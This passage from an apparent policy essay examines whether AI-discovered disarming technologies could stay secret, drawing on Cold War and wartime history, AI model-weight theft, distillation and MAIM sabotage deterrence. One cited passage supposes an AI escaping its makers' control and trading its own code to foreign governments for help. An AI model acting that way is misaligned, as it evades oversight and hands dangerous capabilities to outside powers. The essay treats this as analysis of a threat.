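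The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. A state that discovered a disarming technology could face the same disagreement. It would want proof that rivals had stopped their own research before it gave up its lead, and they would not want to open their laboratories while it still had an advantage.

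The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was much more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and cut this to one site each in 1974. They also banned missile defences based in space. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

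The two governments had advantages that Baruch lacked. Neither had a monopoly to surrender, and both doubted that the defences would work well enough to justify the cost. Missile defences also needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can renounce a technology before either has a decisive lead in it, but weaker evidence that a state would give up a method that already worked.

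Checking would also be harder for some AI discoveries. Satellites could count interceptors much as they counted radars, but software that finds launchers could sit in an ordinary data centre. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make important discoveries in data centres with little for outsiders to observe. A state that promised to delete such software could keep a copy, and its rival would have no reliable way to find out.

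## Fear of copying, and how long the advantage would last

A state that discovers a technology for disarming a rival could be disarmed the same way if the rival obtains it. The discovering state may have more to lose. The United States, for example, has more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines and fights its conventional wars largely from the air. Its officers might reasonably prefer that nobody learned to find submarines or to stop aircraft cheaply.

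The British navy faced this problem before the First World War. In December 1906 it put HMS *Dreadnought* into service, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every older battleship second-rate. Britain had far more older battleships than anyone else, and critics complained that the navy had given up its lead. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for the ship, answered that other navies were about to build similar ones anyway. The United States and Japan were indeed already working on them. Germany's first entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's.

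By Fisher's reasoning, a state gains nothing by holding back a technology that its rival is about to develop. Britain and the United States each had to judge whether this applied to them during the Second World War, with less idea than Fisher had of what the enemy knew.

### Window

"Window" was the British code name for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal especially strongly. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed guns, searchlights and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 54 cm, so British scientists cut the strips to 27 cm. A bundle weighing about half a kilogram gave an echo like a bomber's, and a steady stream of bundles filled the radar screen with false aircraft.

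The scientists tested the foil in early 1942 and found that it worked, but it would also work against British radar. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that the German air force would copy it and could start a new Blitz. The commanders of Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns shared his fear, and British bombers went without Window for more than a year.

German scientists had already come up with the same idea, which they called Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Germany did not pursue it because using it would have shown Britain how to defeat German radar. Both sides were therefore keeping the same secret from each other. German officials did prepare for foil to be used against them. *Düppel considerations*, a chronology of German wartime documents, records that in October 1942 the air ministry called for immediate action against foil.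 The following January, a report from a test site suggested a device that would use the Doppler effect to distinguish fast-moving aircraft from drifting foil.

In a newspaper account of the decision, archived online in New Zealand's Papers Past, Churchill wrote that his experts were convinced Window would cut bomber losses by more than a third. The meeting he described approved its use as soon as a German copy could no longer harm the invasion of Sicily, and gave the highest priority to protecting British radar against foil. By then Britain also had newer radars that used much shorter wavelengths, and it expected them to cope better.

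Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. Its loss rate in raids on the Ruhr that spring and summer had been 4.7 per cent, which would have meant losing 37 aircraft over Hamburg. British listeners heard German controllers arguing with pilots who could not find the bombers. The raids on Hamburg over the following days killed tens of thousands of people.

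British crews suffered for the delay. Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft over the Ruhr between March and July 1943. If Window had prevented a third of those losses, it would have saved about 290 bombers and some 2,000 men in that campaign. The true figure is probably lower, because the Germans would have adapted. After Hamburg they sent up single-seat fighters to look for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires, and they later brought in radars with longer wavelengths. Within a month of the first Hamburg raid they shot down 56 of 727 aircraft attacking Berlin, nearly 8 per cent, though Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight. Churchill still wrote that losses fell to nearly half for some months.

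It is harder to estimate how much damage Britain avoided by waiting. Germany first used its own foil on 7 October 1943, eleven weeks after Hamburg. In its raids on London in early 1944, the foil confused British controllers, and German listeners heard British night fighters chasing one another, but Germany had too few bombers to gain much from this. It did better at Bari in Italy in December 1943, where foil helped its aircraft surprise a crowded harbour and sink more than two dozen ships. If Germany had used foil in 1942, it would have faced older British radars, but much of its air force was by then fighting in the Soviet Union and could hardly have mounted a second Blitz.

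The delay therefore probably did Britain more harm than good. Its one real benefit was that a few months of advantage protected many more aircraft in 1943 than they would have in early 1942, because Bomber Command had roughly doubled in size.

### The proximity fuze

A proximity fuze is a small radio in the nose of a shell that sets off the explosive when it senses a target nearby. Ordinary anti-aircraft shells burst after a set time, so the crew must predict when the shell will reach the aircraft. About a quarter of the five-inch anti-aircraft shells the US Navy fired in 1943 had proximity fuzes, and the Navy credited those shells with about half of the hits, so by that count each was about three times as effective as an ordinary shell.

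The Navy first used the fuze in combat in January 1943, over the Pacific. American and British commanders allowed it only where unexploded shells would fall into the sea or onto friendly ground, because Germany might copy a recovered fuze and use it against Allied bombers. In the summer of 1944, gunners on the English coast fired it at German flying bombs. American artillery in continental Europe began using it that December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes. Shells with the fuze burst above the ground and killed soldiers in trenches that would have protected them from ordinary shells.

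The restriction left Allied armies without the fuze for the first six months after the Normandy landings. Nobody knows how many soldiers died as a result. In return, Germany never put a proximity fuze into service, although its engineers worked on several designs. Even without proximity fuzes, German anti-aircraft guns shot down thousands of Allied aircraft, so a copy could have done great damage. By December 1944 Germany no longer had time to copy the fuze and mass-produce it, so the Allies took little risk by releasing it to their armies.

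Holding back the fuze made more sense than holding back Window, because Germany did not already have a working fuze of its own. But the rule guarded only against capture by enemy soldiers. That same December, Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who spied for the Soviet Union, gave his Soviet contact a working fuze.

### How a rival could get the technology

Some discoveries would be much easier to steal than others. An interceptor design runs to thousands of documents and is useless without a factory to build it. A program that finds launchers in satellite images might fit on a memory card, and a rival that already had the images could run it the same week.

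If the discovery were too well guarded, the rival could try to copy the AI that made it. Pimpale thinks a spy inside an AI company could easily learn how it builds its models, because companies guard these methods much less closely than armed forces guard military secrets. His main evidence is how quickly methods spread. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, the following January. DeepSeek may not have needed to spy, since it could see from o1 that the approach worked.

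Publicly known thefts have mostly involved documents. In 2023 a hacker copied messages from an internal OpenAI discussion forum. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese technology companies.

Stealing a finished model would help a rival more. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with them and enough chips can run the model without retraining it. Pimpale notes that weights can take up several terabytes, which makes them hard to remove unnoticed. At a billion bits a second, two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy. If the developer capped all traffic leaving its data centre at ten million bits a second, it would take more than 18 days. But a cap wouldn't prevent leaks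 by people who have the weights legitimately. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Pimpale cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had tried to copy its Claude models this way. Distillation is hard to stop when a company sells access to the model. A state could prevent it by keeping the model for military use only, but that would end the sales income that pays for much of the research.

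*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a suggestion that an AI that had escaped its makers' control might send its own code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments in exchange for their help. Security clearances would not prevent this kind of leak.

The rival might also discover the method itself. If a commercial model suggested it to one customer, another could get it the same day by asking a similar question. A rival using its own AI would need a model about as capable and would have to think of asking.

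A rival that saw the technology in use would know what to ask. A state that had just lost its missiles could do little with that knowledge, but other states would be watching too. If the United States disarmed Russia this way, China would learn that the technology was possible and probably a good deal about how it worked. Even a successful attack could therefore lead other states to copy the technology, as the discovering state had feared.

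### The Soviet bomb

The best-documented case of copying is the Soviet atomic bomb, which drew on spying, the knowledge that the weapon worked, and the Soviet Union's own research. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy 50 months later, on 29 August 1949.

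Most of that time went into making plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, then build a reactor and a plant to process the reactor's fuel. Its first production reactor did not start until June 1948. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved the project one or two years, so without them the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951.

American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it might need up to 20 years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A government that discovers a disarming technology could overestimate its lead in the same way, particularly if it does not know what spies have already taken.

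The Soviet case suggests that a rival with stolen plans for interceptors would still need years to build them. Software requires nothing like the plutonium plant, so the case gives no reason to expect a similar delay in copying it. Rendall and colleagues report the view, which two of them had defended in an earlier paper, that espionage could make any advantage from AI short-lived. That is plausible for programs and the models that write them, but a rival would still have to build any satellites, drones or interceptors the programs controlled.

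### How far behind the rival's AI is

The AI lead sets a rough limit on how long a rival would need to make the discovery without stealing it. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found the same average lead since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

If that seven-month lag held and an American model found a method in January, a Chinese model would be capable of finding it by August. If China then took another five months to find it, the United States would have had the method to itself for a year.

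Some developers publish their models' weights, so other states can use those models without stealing them. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Pimpale expects that in the 2030s Russia will have to use open models several years behind the frontier. For the gap to grow that much, developers would have to stop publishing their strongest models, or closed models would have to pull far ahead. If the gap stayed at a few months, Russia could download an AI nearly as good as its rival's, but it would still need the chips to run the AI and the industry to build what the AI designed.

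These estimates compare scores on general tests. They do not measure how good a model is at designing sensors, and a government may keep a better model secret, so the true gap in military research could be much larger or smaller than seven months.

### Secrecy law and a private AI developer

American law gives the government several ways to keep a discovery secret, but lawmakers wrote most of them for paper documents and government laboratories.

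The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when somebody files for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and not to file for a patent abroad. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders are in force. An AI company that found a way to track submarines could avoid this process by not applying for a patent.

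Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. They could not at first classify a discovery that a company made with its own model and money. The government could change that by hiring the company to develop the method, and the staff would then need security clearances. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats them as secret from the start, whoever produces them. A program that finds submarines would probably not count as one.

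Export rules may be the quickest tool. They forbid giving foreigners technical data about weapons without a licence, even if those foreigners are employees inside the United States. AI companies employ many foreigners, so a strict reading of the rules could bar some researchers from their own project.

None of these laws can make people forget what they have learned. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. With AI, an order that silences a developer's employees also does not stop its commercial model from giving the same answer to the next customer. The developer would have to block the question or withdraw the model, and a careful observer might learn from either step where to look.

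A secret is much more likely to last if few people know it. If each person who knows it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 5 per cent with 1,000 people and about 86 per cent with 50. An AI laboratory could perhaps confine a program to 50 people, but building thousands of interceptors would involve many more.

### What secrecy costs

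British scientists helped build the atomic bomb during the war, and the British and American governments agreed to share the work. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off. By then the Soviet Union already had Fuchs's description. Britain went on to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952, and the two countries did not resume full nuclear cooperation until 1958.

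A method for finding submarines would put more strain on the alliance. If the United States kept the method to itself, Britain would go on relying on its one submarine at sea without the countermeasures it needed. If Britain learned two years later what its ally had known, it would have good reason to doubt other American assurances. Telling Britain would mean that more people knew about the method, and France would have an equally strong claim to be told.

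Secrecy also slows research. Pimpale reports that Anthropic considers its own security measures a meaningful handicap against competitors that do less. If security slowed a laboratory's work by 20 per cent, the laboratory would fall nearly five months behind schedule over two years, losing most of a seven-month lead. The delay would still be worthwhile if the security prevented leaks that would have saved a rival more than five months over the same period. Fuchs and his fellow spies saved the Soviet Union more time than that.

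### Fielding, countering and copying

How long an advantage lasts depends on when the discovering state can field the technology, when the rival can counter it and when the rival can copy it. The state has an advantage only from the day the technology is ready until the rival's countermeasure is. The countermeasure's date depends in turn on when the rival notices. If the state fields the technology in month *f*, and the rival notices in month *n* and takes *r* months to respond, the advantage in months is:

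A = n + r − f

If the result is zero or less, the state never has an advantage. The table compares two hypothetical technologies, with months counted from discovery. The rival takes 24 months to respond in both cases.

| | Shield of interceptors in orbit | Software that finds launchers in existing images |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for use | Month 60 | Month 6 |
| Rival notices | Month 12 | Month 18 |
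| Rival has a countermeasure | Month 36 | Month 42 |
| Advantage | None | 36 months |

Nobody can launch thousands of satellites in secret, so the rival counters the shield two years before it is finished. The software gives its owner a three-year advantage, even though the rival responds to it at least as quickly as to the shield.

Building the shield faster could give the state an advantage. If AI let the state build it in 20 months, and the rival noticed after four months and took another 24 to develop a countermeasure, the shield would work for eight months before the countermeasure arrived in month 28. But if the rival's own AI halved its response time to 12 months, the countermeasure would be ready in month 16 and the shield would again come too late. Faster building therefore helps little if the rival also speeds up its response.

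The software's three-year advantage could also end sooner. A rival that suspected its launchers were visible could move them more often, which might take a month to organise instead of two years. The advantage would then last 13 months, or less if a spy reported the software in its first week.

If the rival had its own version of the software by month 30, each side could find the other's launchers from then until the end of the 36 months. This would matter little to the United States, which has no mobile launchers. If the software found submarines instead, American submarines would be exposed from month 30 onwards. But the discovering state would have known about the danger since the first month, and could have spent two and a half years on decoys and new patrol routes. Britain similarly made protecting its own radar a priority before it used Window.

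Real advantages have sometimes lasted much longer. As an example of a temporary advantage, Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and American officials later blamed him for showing the Soviet navy how easily its submarines could be followed. Much quieter Soviet submarines began to arrive only in the late 1970s. A rival that needs new submarines to fix a weakness can therefore remain vulnerable for a decade after learning about it.

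### Testing the estimate of two to five years

Pimpale estimates a "breakout time" of two to five years, measured from when a state gains a sufficient AI lead to when it is ready to strike. He allows two to four years for surveillance and three to five for missile defence. Since he considers missile defence indispensable, three years seems a more natural minimum than two, unless the state started building before it gained its lead.

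American programmes have usually taken longer to produce a large force, even when they had high priority.

| Programme | Start | First in service or in orbit | Large force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris missile submarines | December 1956 | November 1960, after 3 years 11 months | 41 submarines in 1967, after about 10 years |
| Minuteman silo missiles | February 1958 | October 1962, after 4 years 8 months | 800 missiles in June 1965, after 7 years 4 months |
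| F-35 fighter | October 2001 | July 2015, after 13 years 9 months | 1,000 aircraft in early 2024, after 22 years |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | December 2002 | July 2004, after 1 year 7 months | 44 interceptors in November 2017, after about 15 years |
| Starlink communications satellites | January 2015 | May 2019, after 4 years 4 months | About 7,000 satellites in early 2025, after 10 years |

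Only the midcourse defence had anything in place within two years, and its engineers had been working on the technology since the 1990s. None of the five produced a large force within five years, although in some cases the government did not want to go faster.

Minuteman took 56 months to put its first missiles into service and another 32 to reach 800. If AI made the first stage of a similar programme ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the whole programme would take about 38 months, within Pimpale's range. But the first stage included test flights, building factories and digging silos, which AI might not speed up as much. If AI made only half of that stage ten times faster, the total would be about 63 months, slightly beyond his upper limit.

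Launching the interceptors could take longer than designing them. Putting Pimpale's 100,000 one-ton satellites into orbit over four years would mean launching 25,000 tons a year, or nearly five flights a week by a rocket that could carry 100 tons. SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025. Even if every flight had carried 17 tons, roughly the most that rocket lifts when SpaceX recovers its booster, the total would have been only 2,800 tons. The smaller constellation of about 12,500 interceptors, which might be enough against one missed submarine, would need 3,100 tons a year over the same four years, close to what SpaceX could already launch. The timetable therefore depends heavily on how many interceptors the attacker needs.

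According to Pimpale, the attacker also needs three things at once: a way to delay the rival's launch on warning, a way to find or disable nearly all of the forces that could survive an attack, and a missile defence that can stop whatever is left. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready within five years, the chance of all three being ready by then would be about 34 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the same AI would help with all three, but the attacker would still have to wait for the slowest one.

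In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects a delay while people settle thousands of small questions about producing and using a new weapon. No engineering estimate captures this delay. Pimpale partly agrees with Fearon. He writes that much of the knowledge needed to manufacture interceptors in quantity is tacit (workers have it but nobody has written it down), so AI may not be able to automate it.

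Slow implementation would also hold back a rival that copied the technology, which makes hardware safer to reveal than software. But it might not hold back both sides equally. Fearon suggests that the greatest military gains could go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that a state's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on the AI. Pimpale considers China's industry stronger than America's. A rival with a stronger industry could therefore copy a new interceptor a year after another state discovered it and still field it first.

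The size of the lead is a bigger problem for the estimate than the pace of procurement. If the American lead stayed at seven months and building took three years, China would have AI as good as the AI that made the discovery for the last 29 months, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale replies that self-improving AI would widen the lead, so American models would be far ahead by then. His estimate of two to five years therefore applies to a state whose lead lasts for years and keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the American lead has never exceeded 14 months.

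## How a threatened rival would respond

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may react to a technology that does not work. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A rival's leaders would know less about the technology than its owner does, so they would base their plans on guesses.

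The table lists the rival's main options, from mildest to most dangerous.

| Response | What it needs | What risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate limits | Something to trade and a way to check compliance | The other side may use the talks to gain time |
| Hide weapons and deploy decoys | Some idea of how the enemy finds the weapons | Scattered weapons are harder to guard and control |
| Build more warheads | Nuclear material, missiles and several years | An arms race |
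| Build new means of delivery | Long development and testing | Accidents, and weapons that no treaty covers |
| Launch sooner, or let others decide | New orders, and sensors to give warning | Nuclear war caused by a false alarm |
| Sabotage the AI project | Access to its networks, suppliers or buildings | Retaliation |
| Attack first | Enough force to stop the project or disarm its owner | The war that deterrence was meant to prevent |

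Apart from hiding its forces, a rival's safer responses mostly take longer. Building warheads or negotiating a treaty takes years, but a government can change its launch orders in days. A rival that learned of the danger late might therefore start with the more dangerous options.

Building more warheads helps only if the technology lets some through. If an attacker could stop 99 per cent of China's 620 warheads, about six would arrive, and China would need 1,000 to expect ten. If the attacker could stop 99.9 per cent, China would need 10,000 to expect the same ten. A rival would then do better to look for a way to deliver warheads that the technology did not cover.

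### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The Soviet Union in the 1980s is the best-documented case of a state facing such a threat. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy missiles in flight. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Reagan admitted in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union and predicted a race in both offensive and defensive weapons.

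Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov studied how to defeat the shield and concluded that countermeasures would cost far less than the shield itself. The Soviet Union could use decoys, build missiles that burned out sooner, or attack the satellites.

At first the Soviet government chose a more expensive response. In 1985 it approved a plan with nearly 300 projects, including missile defences and space weapons of its own. The design bureaus had already wanted money for many of these projects, so the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was partly an excuse to fund them. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, an 80-ton mock-up of a laser battle station. It fired its engines while facing the wrong way and fell into the Pacific.

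By then Mikhail Gorbachev was promising an "asymmetric" response, meaning cheap countermeasures instead of a matching shield. One result was the Topol-M, a missile designed with missile defences in mind.

American officials had set themselves a similar test. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, said that a defence had to survive attack and be cheaper to expand than the missiles it was meant to stop. SDI never passed this test, and by 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on it without building the shield that the Soviet Union had been preparing for.

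### Reagan's offer to share

Within a week of the speech, Reagan suggested giving the technology to the Soviet Union. He repeated the idea for years and made the offer to Gorbachev in person at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even milking machines. He said sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

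Reagan may well have meant his offer to share the shield, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt it. Reagan could not bind his successors. American officers would have resisted handing over a design that showed how to defeat their own shield. The United States would also have had the shield first, leaving the Soviet Union exposed until its copy was ready. Gorbachev's remark about machine tools was fair too. In 1987 there was uproar in Washington because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for cutting quieter submarine propellers.

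The summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and the two leaders signed one that December. By the time Gorbachev changed his position, Soviet scientists had become more confident that the shield would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had also argued publicly for separating the treaty from SDI. The Soviet government became easier to negotiate with once it feared SDI less, although it also had economic reasons to want a treaty.

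An offer to share an AI discovery would avoid one of these problems, because a state could hand over a program in an afternoon. But the rival could not be sure it had received the latest version.

### Russia's new weapons

The United States left the 1972 missile-defence treaty in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons and said they were Russia's answer to the American withdrawal:

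- Sarmat, a heavy missile that can fly over the South Pole, away from the main American radars.
- Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that Russia put into service in 2019.
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Putin announced a successful long flight in October 2025.
- Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, which avoids missile defences altogether. Putin announced a test of it the same month.

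The designs support Putin's explanation, since Russia would hardly need a nuclear-powered torpedo against an undefended enemy. The timing fits less well. Soviet engineers were working on Avangard's predecessor in the 1980s, in response to SDI. Sarmat replaces an ageing Ukrainian-built missile, so Russia would have needed a new heavy missile anyway. Russia could also already overwhelm the 44 American interceptors with ordinary warheads. It was probably guarding against what American defences might become, but its leaders and arms makers also had other reasons to want the weapons.

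The new weapons also create new dangers. In August 2019 an explosion during work that American officials linked to Burevestnik killed at least five Russian specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city.

### China's build-up

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads, about a third of the current figure. Researchers found the three new silo fields in satellite images in 2021. American officials said China also sent a glide vehicle most of the way round the world that summer, but China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

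China has given no detailed reason for its build-up. It says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and will never use them first. Analysts suggest several motives, including American missile defence, accurate American conventional weapons, a wish for more freedom to act against Taiwan, and status. The 2021 test is the best evidence that missile defence is a motive, because a weapon that can arrive from an unexpected direction is most useful against a defended country. Fear of a first strike explains the silos at least as well as missile defence does, since an attacker would have to use warheads on all of them.

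### Reactions to Golden Dome

In May 2025, Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as deeply destabilising. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder at first, calling the project a matter for the United States to decide, but he said it made arms talks necessary.

That September, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he warned that putting interceptors in space could undo this. No new treaty followed, and in September 2026 Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. He said all three countries were upgrading their arsenals to close what they saw as gaps in deterrence.

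Rivals' objections are on record, but it is harder to show that Golden Dome has changed their weapons. Russia had announced its new weapons and China had dug its silos before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so neither can be a response to it. The Chinese satellite that reportedly fired at a missile in October 2026 could be an early step in imitating Golden Dome, or it could come from an older programme.

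### States that rely on conventional missiles

Iran has a weak air force and no nuclear weapons, so it has long relied on missiles to deter Israel and the United States. South Korea plans to use conventional missiles against North Korea's leaders and launch sites. A technology that disabled such missiles would leave these states with fewer options than Russia or China would have.

A threatened rival could dig deeper tunnels and buy more drones. It could also threaten other kinds of harm, such as mining a shipping route or launching cyberattacks on power grids. South Korea could ask for more American protection, but Iran has no ally that would fight for it.

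Such a state could also try to build a nuclear weapon. This usually takes years, and an enemy may find out and attack first. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, more secret programme. North Korea often defends its own nuclear weapons by pointing to Libya, which gave up its nuclear project in 2003 and whose government fell in 2011 after months of NATO air attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors after the war of June 2025.

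Technology that could find trucks carrying conventional missiles could also find trucks carrying nuclear ones. A small state would therefore need a nuclear bomb it could deliver another way, such as by smuggling. The technology could thus lead to more nuclear states whose weapons were hard to monitor.

### Launching sooner

A rival that cannot hide its missiles can fire them before they are destroyed. It might adopt a policy of launch on warning, give field commanders authority to fire, or build a system that fires automatically. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to maintain human control. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces already calls for an immediate and automatic strike if an attack endangers the forces' command system.

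These changes cost much less than new submarines, but they make mistakes more dangerous. Nobody knows how often a false alarm would pass every check, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance was 0.5 per cent each year. A state that launched on warning would then have about a 14 per cent chance of an accidental launch over 30 years. Giving commanders authority to launch once the leaders are dead removes some of the time pressure, but a commander might wrongly conclude that the leaders had been killed.

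Kimball proposes that nuclear states commit to human control of any nuclear launch and discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. A state that believed its rival could destroy its command system within minutes might publicly commit to human control while secretly preparing an automatic launch system.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how two states that both prefer peace could still go to war because each fears that the other is about to strike. A disarming technology would make this danger worse, as a simple example shows.

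Let peace be worth 10 to a state, being struck first −10, and striking first −5. If the state thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

Striking is better when −5 is greater than 10 − 20p, or when p is above 75 per cent. If a new technology raises the value of striking first from −5 to 2, peace is still much better than war, but the state would do better to strike once p is above 40 per cent.

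The enemy's position changes too, even though it lacks the technology and its own ability to attack has not improved. If being struck first would now leave it disarmed, that outcome might be worth −20 to it instead of −10, and its threshold would then fall from 75 per cent to 50 per cent.

These fears can reinforce each other. Suppose the technology's owner sees a 30 per cent chance that the enemy has already decided to attack, so it waits. It then realises that the enemy may fear it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an enemy that had not decided to attack will panic and strike, the total chance of attack rises to 44 per cent (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). That is above the owner's new threshold of 40 per cent but far below the old one of 75 per cent.

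The example shows why secure forces give both sides less reason to strike first. If the enemy puts more submarines to sea, the owner gains less by striking first, and the enemy has less to fear from waiting. But the example leaves out much of what leaders do in a crisis, such as talking to each other. It also puts a number on nuclear war and weighs it against other outcomes, which most leaders would refuse to do.

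### Threatening to sabotage the AI

A rival could also attack the AI project before it produces a weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none should make the bid. The sabotage would start with covert interference in model training and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down.

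Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They say rivals should act when a state lets a large number of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. The data centres needed for this are large, hot and hard to bury, so a rival could hit them. They also point out that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the sabotage would ruin the project whoever carried it out.

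Much of the criticism concerns what a rival can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for a threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder has called for an international halt to frontier AI development, adds that a commercial model trained to write better programs also gets better at AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds the reasoning circular, because rivals are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

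Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down its power grid. Their argument is reasonable if automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as they say most forecasts suggest. It is much weaker if the research takes days or weeks, because a rival would have no time to send a warning and wait for an answer.

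Critics also doubt that states would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the risk of retaliation could also deter the saboteur, since American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

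Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. A delay might still be enough for China to catch up. If the United States led by seven months and each attack delayed it by four months, two attacks would erase its lead. Russia is too far behind to catch up this way.

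A state might also keep trying because success would be so valuable. Even if sabotage stopped nine attempts in ten, the state would gain on average by trying, as long as the gain from a success was more than nine times the loss from a failure. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still help, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

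Mazarr's more basic objection is that nuclear deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps would make it more manageable. Their argument depends on the race being as dangerous as they think. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, MAIM's threats would create a new danger.

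Sabotage also has to come early. Once a state has copied a method for finding submarines onto several separate computers, destroying the data centre that produced it achieves little.

### The Manhattan Trap

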